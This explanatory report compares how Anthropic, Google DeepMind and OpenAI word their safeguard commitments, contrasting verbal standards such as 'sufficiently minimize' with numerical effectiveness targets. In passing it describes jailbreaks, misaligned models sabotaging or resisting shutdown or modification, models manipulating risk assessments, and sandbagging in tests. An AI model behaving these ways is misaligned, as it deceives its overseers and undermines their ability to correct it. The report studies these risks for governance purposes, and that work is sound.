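# Verbal safeguard commitments and numerical effectiveness targets in frontier AI safety frameworks

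## What is the difference between an if-then commitment and a numerical target?

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's policy for testing its highly capable AI models for severe risks and responding to the results. These policies most often cover AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that works on AI evaluations. Companies often rewrite their frameworks. METR's index of them, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4.

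Most frameworks are built on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering or monitoring its use, limiting who has access, or protecting its weights (the learned parameters, which are enough to run the model) from theft. Developers usually describe the required protection in words, as OpenAI does when it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Some risk researchers want them to set a numerical target, which is a measurable level of protection derived from a stated tolerance for harm. Under a verbal commitment, somebody has to judge at the time whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas a developer with a numerical target decides beforehand which test result will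 count as sufficient.

### Why developers tie safeguards to capabilities

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the usual reference for if-then commitments. Karnofsky defines an if-then commitment as a commitment that if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. His running example is a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it.

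The main argument for waiting until a model has a dangerous capability before requiring safeguards is the burden they impose. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" them by finding patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. In 2024 Karnofsky called reliable refusal an open problem, aside from the useless solution of a model that refuses nearly everything. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also undo its refusal training, so the developer would need strong security even if nobody could jailbreak the model. Requiring both reliable refusal and strong security for every model would impose that burden on many systems that could not help anyone build a weapon.

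People who disagree about the future can also sign the same conditional promise. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities within a year or two will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks those capabilities will never arrive will expect it to produce little more than some testing. The commitment helps a company plan as well. If the company forecasts that a capability is three years away, it knows how long it has to build the safeguards.

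The "if" half of the commitment is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers a safeguard requirement. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments suited a small number of discrete catastrophes that a developer can prevent. He thought they were less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better. He also expected voluntary promises to fail under commercial pressure unless regulation eventually backed them.

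### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and firms from China and the United Arab Emirates among the sixteen. Four more companies had joined by the time of METR's survey.

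The signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing these risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the full text of the pledge. Each company undertakes to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it plans to keep risks within them. It will continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in extreme cases it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

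The signatories promised to keep *risk* below a threshold, but most frameworks set their thresholds on *capability*, which a closing note to the pledge expressly allows. Safeguards can reduce risk without reducing capability. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens lowers the chance that someone gets harmful help but doesn't change the model's underlying knowledge, so a developer cannot bring a model back below a capability threshold by adding one. A company that has set only capability thresholds therefore still needs a second standard, for how much risk may remain after the safeguards are in place. The Seoul text contains no such standard. The closest it comes is a sentence in the same closing note: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

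### Risk tolerance, residual risk and their indicators

Risk management, as practised in nuclear power and aviation, has a vocabulary for that second standard. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues brought much of it into the debate about AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Most of them work at SaferAI, which also grades companies' AI safety frameworks.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. Campos and colleagues propose that developers record two levels for every risk, one before mitigation and one after. The level after mitigation depends partly on things outside the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists screening DNA synthesis orders as a measure that makes a biological attack less likely. Where that screening works, a model filter with the same failure rate leaves less residual risk.

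Risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer, or society, will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability and severity per unit of time, for example as less than an X percent chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to price, they accept a limit on the probability of a described event, such as a 10 percent limit on the chance per year that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. In principle, they want regulators to set the figure through a democratic process. They argue that a developer that never states a tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts the remaining risk, but outsiders cannot see the figure. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly notes that risk thresholds are often implicit in a company's responses, such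 as restricting access or delaying a release.

Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack directly, so Campos and colleagues use measurable stand-ins. A key risk indicator (KRI) stands in for the level of risk. It is usually a model's score on a test of some dangerous capability, but they also want developers to watch outside signals, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. A key control indicator (KCI) stands in for how well the safeguards work. Their examples include a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark before release and the number of jailbroken interactions per month afterwards. A developer sets an effectiveness target by specifying the value a KCI must reach.

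In "key control indicator", "control" has the general risk-management meaning of any measure that reduces a risk, from a content filter to a locked server room. AI safety researchers also use "AI control" for a narrower research programme on containing models that may be trying to subvert the safeguards around them. A key control indicator need not relate to that programme.

### One commitment in two forms

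A developer might promise, "If the model can help a novice build a biological weapon, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk." This is a verbal standard, a requirement stated in words that take judgement to apply.

The same developer could keep the trigger but set a numerical target: "If the model can help a novice build a biological weapon, no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain that help may succeed. We will test this by giving ten experienced testers an agreed list of requests and forty hours each with the deployed system." The figures are invented, but a usable target needs this kind of detail, because a maximum success rate means little unless the developer specifies who is attacking, for how long, and what counts as a success.

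The numerical version still requires judgement, because someone had to decide that one success in a thousand was tolerable and that ten testers fairly represented the people who might misuse the model. The difference is that the company can choose the figure of 1 in 1,000 before anyone knows whether the model will pass, whereas under the verbal version it interprets "sufficiently" when the model is finished and a release date is approaching.

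A safeguard commitment, whether verbal or numerical, has three parts: a trigger, a required level of protection, and evidence that the safeguards reach that level. A developer can write each part in words or numbers, independently of the others.

| Part of the commitment | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological threats (OpenAI) | With the model's advice, a non-expert with about $50,000 and six months has a better than 10 percent chance of success (Karnofsky) |
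| Required level of protection | A determined actor would "reliably fail" to get the advice (Karnofsky) | At most 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds in the specified test (invented example) |
| Evidence | Expert testers try to defeat the safeguards and judge them sufficient | About 3,000 attempts, all of which fail (invented example) |

Karnofsky's own model commitment includes numbers for the trigger but not for the safeguards. In the main text, the trigger is a "substantial chance" that a malicious actor succeeds in producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In footnotes, he suggests specifying an actor with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent. He gives no figures for the safeguards, which require that a determined actor "reliably fail" to obtain the advice and that it be "highly unlikely" that a terrorist could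 obtain the weights.

Triggers can also be vague, and adding figures does not make them easy to test. Determining for certain whether a model had crossed Karnofsky's threshold would require an experiment in which non-experts tried to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, ranging from laboratory work on harmless organisms to written questions about biology. In a later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that the companies' triggers left "a lot of room for interpretation" about how to test for them. He proposed pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model did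 well on such a test, its developer would have no practical way left to show that the capability was absent, and should arguably act as though it were present.

The third part, evidence, is easy to confuse with the second, the required level. The required level describes how well the safeguards must perform, and evidence is the reason to believe they perform that well. For deployment safeguards, the common method is red teaming, in which a dedicated team, sometimes from outside the company, tries to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. In Karnofsky's account, the team certifies the safeguards only if it fails. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the team tried. If attempts were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of success, all 100 out of 100 attempts would still fail about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To rule out a success rate above 1 in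 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers would need roughly 3,000 attempts with no successes. The real calculation is harder because human attackers learn from one attempt to the next. But a developer can adopt a strict target and then test too lightly to know whether the safeguards meet it.

A numerical effectiveness target is one way of writing an if-then commitment. Developers and their critics largely agree on the if-then form, and most of their dispute is over what level the safeguards must reach. Campos and colleagues, citing Karnofsky, pair each KRI threshold with a KCI threshold "following an 'if-then' logic". Once the model's score passes the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. If they cannot, development stops until they can, which closely resembles the delay in Karnofsky's formula. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier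 Safety Frameworks*, included the same paired rule in their criteria for grading the twelve published frameworks.

They also differ on where that standard should come from. Campos and colleagues want developers to start with a risk tolerance and derive from it the minimum level that safeguards must reach for a given trigger. A developer could instead choose a success rate because it seemed achievable or because a competitor used it. That rate would be just as measurable, but it would not indicate how much harm remained. Karnofsky expected judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance to play a large role in if-then commitments no matter how good the analysis became. Campos and colleagues largely concede this for now, writing that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They treat this as a gap for research to close and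 want developers to set and document a tolerance in the meantime.

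## What do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise about safeguards?

All three developers state the required level of protection in words. The latest versions of their frameworks appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Google DeepMind requires risk to be at an "acceptable level", and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. These phrases are about equally inexact, and the frameworks differ more in who judges the safeguards, on what evidence, and whether a negative judgement stops a release.

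### Anthropic

Anthropic built its early policies around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. At first it listed specific controls for each level. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it kept the levels but mostly described the result safeguards had to achieve, so it could replace measures as it learned more.

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, was an if-then commitment. If a model crossed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 standard for deployment, security, or both, and it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The requirements of the deployment standard depended on who would use the model. Generally available systems had to pass what Anthropic's changelog calls "intensive red-teaming". For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted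 users, the deployment standard instead required access controls and monitoring.

The security standard in version 2.2 did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic thought the main weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, one technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, seemed more likely to allow this than theft of the weights. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company described four layers of deployment safeguards: access controls, real-time screening of prompts and answers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid patching of new jailbreaks.

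With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because it no longer wanted to promise an absolute level of safety regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.4 sets the two side by side for four capability thresholds. In condensed form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
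| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model gives a well-funded team the expertise of a world-leading specialist | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, extended to well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** A model with wide access and some autonomy could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring, and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
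| **Automated R&D.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal red-teaming and external review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that Anthropic uses to screen users' requests and its main model's responses. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that RAND, an American think tank, defined for protecting model weights.

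Anthropic sets out the safety standard in the industry recommendations, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its expectations vary by threshold. For known weapons and for misaligned systems, it expects to meet the recommendation continuously but offers no guarantee. For automated R&D, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. In its plan for novel weapons, which covers attacks at least as harmful as COVID-19, Anthropic does not say whether it expects to meet the recommendation.

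Anthropic still uses ASL labels for its existing protections, but it found that listing the controls for future models was "overly rigid". Instead, it specifies what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. For known weapons, the argument has to cover both people who use the product and people who steal the weights. It would probably include a strong case that attackers cannot "reliably, sustainably" bypass the protections with jailbreaks. One successful jailbreak would not refute that case, since it might fail on the next attempt or stop working after a patch, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many would. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

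The yardsticks in Anthropic's own plans are relative. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as an earlier generation of classifiers, and its internal red team must become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, in which it pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the red-team goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bounties that it had run against its biological weapons classifiers since April. A stronger red team produces better evidence about the safeguards, but the goal doesn't limit how many weaknesses they may have.

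Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, presenting its evidence and analysing the residual risk from each threat. The *Risk Report* of August 2026 breaks the case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

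Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no veto. Roughly once a year, another third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safety judgements were right.

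The consequences of missing the standard have changed a great deal since version 2.2. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in only two scenarios, both of which involve models past the automated R&D threshold and depend on the position of its competitors. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic therefore makes no firm promise to delay a model that can help with known biological weapons but has not reached the automated R&D threshold, even if the model's safeguards fall short. It does promise to either keep its safeguards in line with the description in its latest Risk Report or report the deviation, and to report any safety goals it fails to meet.

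### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 on its *Frontier safety* page. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more detailed protocols for misaligned models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version, numbered 3.1, added a lower tier of thresholds, stricter security for dangerous misuse capabilities and a short description of the company's governance.

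The main triggers are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind defines each one by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities it would need. Version 3.1 has five CCLs. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The CCLs for cyberattacks and manipulation use the same phrase, although the company calls the manipulation level exploratory. The other two are for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

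The framework does not define "severe" with a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Tracked Capability Levels sit below the CCLs and cover harm that would be "significant but not severe". One covers weapons, and another covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

Google DeepMind tests for these capabilities with what it calls early warning evaluations. Because a model might reach a CCL between rounds of testing, the company also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response. It may then apply safeguards, or move the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the CCL.

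Google DeepMind recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each CCL. For the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It recommends level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. The company weighs these levels against their drawbacks. For instance, it reasons that society could respond to the theft of a dangerous cyber model with automated defences, so the harm to innovation from higher security is probably not justified. The levels describe security goals rather than the concrete measures in RAND's report. A model can pass without the recommended level if Google DeepMind judges its security adequate on other grounds, including the security that other developers apply to similar models.

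Google DeepMind has no equivalent scale for deployment. It considers safeguards adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm from the deployment "to an acceptable level". The company lists factors in this judgement, such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It gives no weights for these factors and no maximum for the remaining risk. The glossary refers to acceptable levels "as determined by the T/CCLs", the two kinds of capability level, but capability levels cannot set a limit on remaining risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation.

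The evidence is a residual risk assessment, which draws on automated tests, red teaming and analysis of how attackers might behave. For example, the company might find that a model refuses harmful requests so often and resists jailbreaks so well that attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards. When a model has reached a CCL, the company must add a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A model at a Tracked Capability Level needs only the residual risk assessment.

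Approval comes from "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a procedure for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the update, welcomes the lower tier of thresholds and the stronger security, but criticises the thin governance section and the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

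Google DeepMind may release the model externally only if the unnamed body finds the risk acceptable. For models that reach a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the same rule applies to high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure. In either case, the company may continue developing a model with inadequate deployment safeguards if it first finds the security of the weights adequate. If a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google DeepMind "aim[s] to share" relevant information with the appropriate government authorities.

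### OpenAI

OpenAI replaced the original beta version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, it promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the new version does not appear to be out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, OpenAI separately described some new practices, including safety cases and a safety review before a model can advance to its next stage. It also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers and a procedure for accepting systemic risks.

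Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither of the other two frameworks is as specific about the scale of harm. However, a risk tolerance also requires a probability, and OpenAI does not state what likelihood of such harm it would accept.

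OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical capability opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but a committee decides whether it has, based on all the available evidence.

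OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before it deploys a model with High capability. In the self-improvement category, however, a High model needs only security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development.

To establish that misuse safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI must show that they address every plausible known route to severe harm. It can do this with one or more of three claims:

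- **Robustness.** Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. OpenAI could test this by red teaming, measuring how much success attackers have for the resources they spend, or by looking at how often jailbreaks occurred in earlier deployments.
- **Usage monitoring.** Some users may get help, but automated systems and human reviewers catch them before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Possible measures include the share of harmful requests that a monitor detects and the time that OpenAI takes to patch a new jailbreak.
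- **Trust-based access.** The people who get the model will not use it for severe harm. OpenAI could check identities, limit some capabilities to trusted customers, and widen access in stages while it watches for abuse.

One claim can be enough for a given route to harm, so a model could be fairly easy to jailbreak and still meet the standard if OpenAI gave it only to people it had good reason to trust. A limit on the jailbreak success rate would therefore measure only part of the protection. The claims still require judgement, as "sufficiently minimize" does, because each route must be "sufficiently addressed" and monitors must act within "an acceptable time frame". OpenAI has a separate set of claims for misaligned models, such as that the model is not capable of acting alone or that human and AI oversight would catch it.

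The framework allows for a numerical target. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to identifying a way to measure its efficacy and "an efficacy threshold", which Campos and colleagues would call a KCI and its threshold. OpenAI's appendix suggests many possible measures, which it describes as illustrative, but no values that they must reach. The framework also does not require the thresholds to be numbers, to follow from a tolerance for harm, or to be made public. OpenAI may have strict internal targets, but outsiders could not learn that from the framework.

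OpenAI gathers the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with the safeguards against it, describes how well they work, assesses the residual risk and notes important limitations. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can recommend deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It tries to keep these changes as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

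The SAG only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can decide without the SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Unlike Google DeepMind, OpenAI identifies who makes the decision, but that person also runs the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI may bring in outside experts or testers, but the framework does not require this for every High model.

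If safeguards for a High capability fall short, OpenAI must not deploy the model until it fixes them or changes the conditions of release. Version 2 of its framework permits weaker safeguards in some cases where a competitor has released a comparable model without similar protection. If evidence emerges after release that a safeguard is failing, OpenAI promises to verify the information and review the safeguards, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

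The rule for Critical capability is stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 specifies none, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement itself discussed the safeguards for Critical capabilities, and still linked to the April 2025 framework.

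### The three frameworks compared

None of the three frameworks contains a published effectiveness target for misuse safeguards. Their figures mostly concern capability or harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The developers have been more willing to put numbers on the trigger for safeguards than on the level of protection required.

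| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025); rewrite under way |
| **Trigger** | Four thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated R&D | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; lower Tracked Capability Levels | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
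| **Required protection** | Own plan: maintain or improve ASL-3 protections. Industry recommendation: catastrophic harm not "significantly more likely" | Residual risk at "an acceptable level"; a recommended security level for each CCL | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| **Required evidence** | A Risk Report every three to six months; a "strong argument" under the industry recommendations | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at a CCL | Safeguards Report, with an unpublished efficacy threshold for each safeguard |
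| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the SAG; the board can reverse the decision |
| **If the standard is missed** | Disclosure; a firm promise of delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No external release, and no high-risk internal use for AI research and misalignment risks | High: no deployment. Critical: halt development until safeguards are specified |

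## What does "sufficiently reduces risk" allow a developer to do?

A developer that promises to reduce risk "sufficiently" has promised to judge whether its safeguards are adequate and to act on that judgement. It would break the promise if it released a model without assessing the safeguards or while believing them to be inadequate. The wording rules out little else, so two companies with the same model and the same test results could make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promise.

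A commitment to safeguards that "sufficiently reduce risk" leaves room for disagreement about how much risk may remain, which attackers the safeguards must stop, what evidence is good enough, and who decides. Under some provisions, what counts as sufficient can also depend on what competitors do.

### How much risk may remain

To "minimize" a risk ordinarily means to reduce it as far as possible, but OpenAI qualifies the verb with "sufficiently" and doesn't say how much reduction is enough. Suppose a company estimates that releasing a model, with every safeguard in place, adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, which falls within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Under OpenAI's wording, the company's safety committee could approve the release because the attack is very unlikely. It could also refuse because the expected toll is one death every two years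 and better filters might cut that to one every two hundred.

Anthropic also considers benefits, and its Risk Reports explain whether it believes a model's risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". A company that expected a biology model to speed up vaccine research could therefore release it at a level of risk it would not accept from a less useful one. Another company with the same expectations could withhold it on the grounds that the people who would die in an attack never agreed to that trade-off.

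### Which attackers the safeguards must stop

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But a novice in biology may be an expert at jailbreaking, or may copy an expert's method from a forum. Two developers could therefore both test their safeguards against people who know little about weapons and reach opposite decisions. One could use biology students who have never attacked a model, find that they all fail, and release the model. The other could hire professional jailbreakers, see them succeed in an afternoon, and hold the model back.

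Anthropic describes some attackers in more detail. For novel weapons, it has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. For automated R&D, its recommendations to the industry cover insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive.

The same recommendations say developers should calibrate security against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", because participants in such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the United States and China signed a safety agreement, one developer might consider it credible and stop preparing for theft by Chinese intelligence, while a more sceptical developer kept its defences. Both could claim to follow the recommendation, but only the second would have secured its weights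 against a major state.

### What evidence is good enough

Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. For sabotage by a misaligned model, the argument may at first be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies.

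A model that succeeds in only a few of its covert sabotage tests could fall on either side of that line. One developer might conclude that the model is still too weak to do serious damage and give it wide access to internal systems. Another might treat the few successes as a warning and refuse access until it had reviewed the model's code and watched its behaviour for months.

The evidence is harder to judge once AI systems produce much of it. Anthropic warns that, past the automated R&D threshold, models might do a large share of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" then. One developer could meet its own idea of a high standard by having staff check a sample of the model's work, while another could reject any analysis the model had contributed to.

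OpenAI expressly allows two approaches to a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in tests than it would in real use. A developer may find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. If the new tests put a model just below the High threshold and the upper bound is just above it, the choice of method determines whether the model needs High safeguards.

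### Whose judgement prevails

If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group thought a model's safeguards were insufficient, the chief executive could accept that view and hold back the model, or disagree and release it. Either decision would follow the procedure, although the board could reverse it. In practice, safeguards are considered sufficient if the person with the final say thinks they are.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this point about risk assessments in general. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who decides what such a report must contain and whether it is good enough. He values the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published, and thinks they often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts. But he doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that a company acting in bad faith would find hard to game. He writes that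 if a company ignores the spirit of the exercise, outsiders can at most notice.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds beyond which a developer could not proceed without matching improvements in safety. The essay proposes no values for these thresholds, as Diario TI noted in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. "Unacceptable" is as open to interpretation as "sufficient", but regulators would interpret it instead of the company selling the model.

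### When the standard depends on competitors

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the world is already exposed to the danger, so OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of it. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

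These conditions still permit very different decisions. If a rival's model refused half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's refused 99 percent, OpenAI could leave its safeguards unchanged. It could also let its refusal rate fall to 60 percent and remain more protective than the rival, provided it announced the change and judged that the added risk was not meaningful.

Anthropic reached a similar position through a different argument when it stopped promising an absolute level of safety. It now argues that society should care about the risk from the whole industry. In its view, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but wants to be ready for it.

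An appendix to the policy sets out the two scenarios in which Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes the automated R&D threshold. Either Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same safety standard, or it has a significant lead over them. Nobody has settled how long a lead counts as significant. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. With a three-month lead, Anthropic could decide that it had time to delay and must do so, or that it was in a close race and had no obligation to delay.

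The promise is also weakest when the industry is most dangerous. Anthropic must be careful if every competitor is, but it has made no firm promise to wait if several are reckless and close behind.

#### How absolute risk can rise

Both companies are concerned with marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already cause. A rule that limits only marginal risk can let total risk grow indefinitely.

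Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 percent, and one careless developer raises it to 2 percent. Five others then release models under a rule that lets each raise the existing risk by up to a tenth. If each uses the full allowance, the first brings the chance to 2.2 percent, which becomes the baseline for the next, and the fifth brings it to about 3.2 percent. All five have complied, but the risk is more than three times its original level. A fixed ceiling of 1.5 percent would have blocked all five releases, because the risk was already 2 percent.

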